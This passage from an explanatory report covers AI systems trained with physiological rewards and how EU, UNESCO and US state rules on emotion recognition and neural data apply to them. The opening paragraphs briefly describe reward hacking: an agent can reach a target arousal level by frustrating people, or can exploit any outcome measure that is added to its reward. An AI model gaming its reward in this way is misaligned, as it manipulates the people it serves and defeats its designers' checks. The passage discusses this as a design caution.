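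A target range, like the one for the *PulseRide* wheelchair, limits how far the agent pushes the body signal, because the agent gains nothing by pushing further once the signal is in range. But the range doesn't control how the agent gets it there. A game can bring a player to moderate arousal through frustration as well as fun.

The designer also needs to measure the outcome with an instrument that doesn't supply the reward. *PulseRide* recorded muscle activity for this purpose. A car's designers could count near misses, and a school could test vocabulary. Once a designer adds such a measure to the reward, the agent can exploit it too, so at least one measure should stay out of training.

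### Emotions at work and in education

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 to companies that sell systems for this purpose and to organisations that use them. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

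The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data. The Act defines this broadly as personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's examples include heartbeats and electrocardiograms but not skin conductance, though the definition probably covers it. In one example that comes close to a physiological reward, an education institution may use eye tracking to spot cheating in an online exam, but not to detect "emotional arousal and anxiousness".

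Pain and fatigue count as physical states, not emotions. A system that detects a tired driver in order to prevent an accident therefore falls outside the ban. The Commission treats stress more strictly:

- Employers may not justify general monitoring of stress levels on health or safety grounds.
- They may not use AI devices to measure anxiety from stress levels unless high stress or poor concentration would create a specific danger, for example around dangerous machines or chemicals.
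- If that exception applies, they may not use the data for anything else, such as judging performance.

Systems that detect burnout or depression at work or in education also remain banned.

The Commission also interprets the medical exception narrowly. Therapeutic use requires a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. The exception can cover helping employees or students with autism, but not monitoring general well-being.

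Any use under either exception must be strictly necessary, and the assessment must cover less intrusive ways to achieve the same purpose. A factory robot that reads a worker's heartbeat might fail this test if it could protect the worker just as well by measuring distance, as Hostettler and colleagues' robot did.

The table applies the Commission's interpretation to systems like those in the experiments. A court might decide differently.

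| System | Probable position in the EU |
|---|---|
| Robot arm that detects anxiety to make work more pleasant | Banned at work |
| The same arm, used only where a stressed worker could get hurt | Possible safety exception |
| Classroom robot rewarded for happy faces | Banned if a school uses it |
| Wheelchair that responds to physical exertion | Probably not emotion recognition |
| Car that detects a private passenger's anxiety | Allowed, but high-risk |
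| Car trained with a frozen predictor, with no sensor on the passenger | Probably outside the emotion rules |

The last car probably falls outside the rules on emotion recognition because it estimates how people tend to react to a road and infers nothing from its passenger's body. Data protection law still applies to the recordings used to train it. The Commission counts a car as a workplace when someone works in it, so a taxi company could be banned from inferring its driver's anxiety but not its passenger's.

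### Where the ban is unclear

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the line between emotions and physical states such as fatigue is thin. This is especially a problem for bodily signals such as heart rate, which can change with either. The law might ban one company's system and allow another's because of what each claims to infer, even if both use the same sensor and similar software. A designer can't avoid the ban just by calling the output "arousal", since the Commission's exam example uses that word.

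The definition of biometric data is also in dispute. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data is biometric only if it allows or confirms someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits this condition, and the Commission concludes that the broader definition applies to the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under the Act's introductory text, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If the Court of Justice agreed, many emotion detectors could fall outside the ban, because a system can detect a faster pulse even when it cannot identify the person.

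### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change the emotion ban. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments entered into force on 27 July. From 2 December, they ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They also postponed the duties for high-risk biometric systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which gives developers of emotion recognition for cars, games and homes another 16 months to comply.

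The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would classify as high-risk a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from voice or heart rate, even if only the wearer sees the result. The same would apply to a system that measures players' excitement and frustration to improve a game. Detecting drowsiness to prevent a car accident would not fall into this category.

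Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it, according to the European Commission's summary of the transparency rules. Based on that summary, they don't have to disclose whether the system is learning to change people's emotions as well as detect them.

### Rules beyond the EU

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, covers brain signals. It also covers heart rate variability, skin conductance and eye tracking when someone can use them to infer mental states. It recommends that governments make workplace use strictly voluntary, with workers opting in and free to withdraw at any time, and that they address the ethical questions raised by closed-loop environments. A virtual spider that changes with its viewer's skin conductance is one such environment. The recommendation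 is not legally binding, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes.

Several US states protect "neural data", but their laws give weak protection to sweat and pulse readings. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the states' definitions. California's includes measurements of nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) takes this to exclude physiological data that could reveal a mental state. Montana explicitly excludes the physical effects of nerve activity, such as wider pupils and faster breathing. Colorado covers data from nerves outside the brain, but only when someone uses or intends to use it for identification, and a system can use a bodily signal as a reward without identifying anyone.

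In August 2026, the Russian news agency APN (2026) described a California bill, AB 1883, that would stop employers from using AI surveillance systems to recognise or predict workers' emotions, or to collect data on their nerve activity, with exceptions for safety and some other purposes. In November, Morrison & Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* described California as breaking new ground on neural data in workplace surveillance, which suggests that some version of the bill became law. For skin conductance and pulse, the rule on emotions would matter more than the rule on neural data, because the emotion rule would apply whether or not sweat counts as a measurement of nerve activity.
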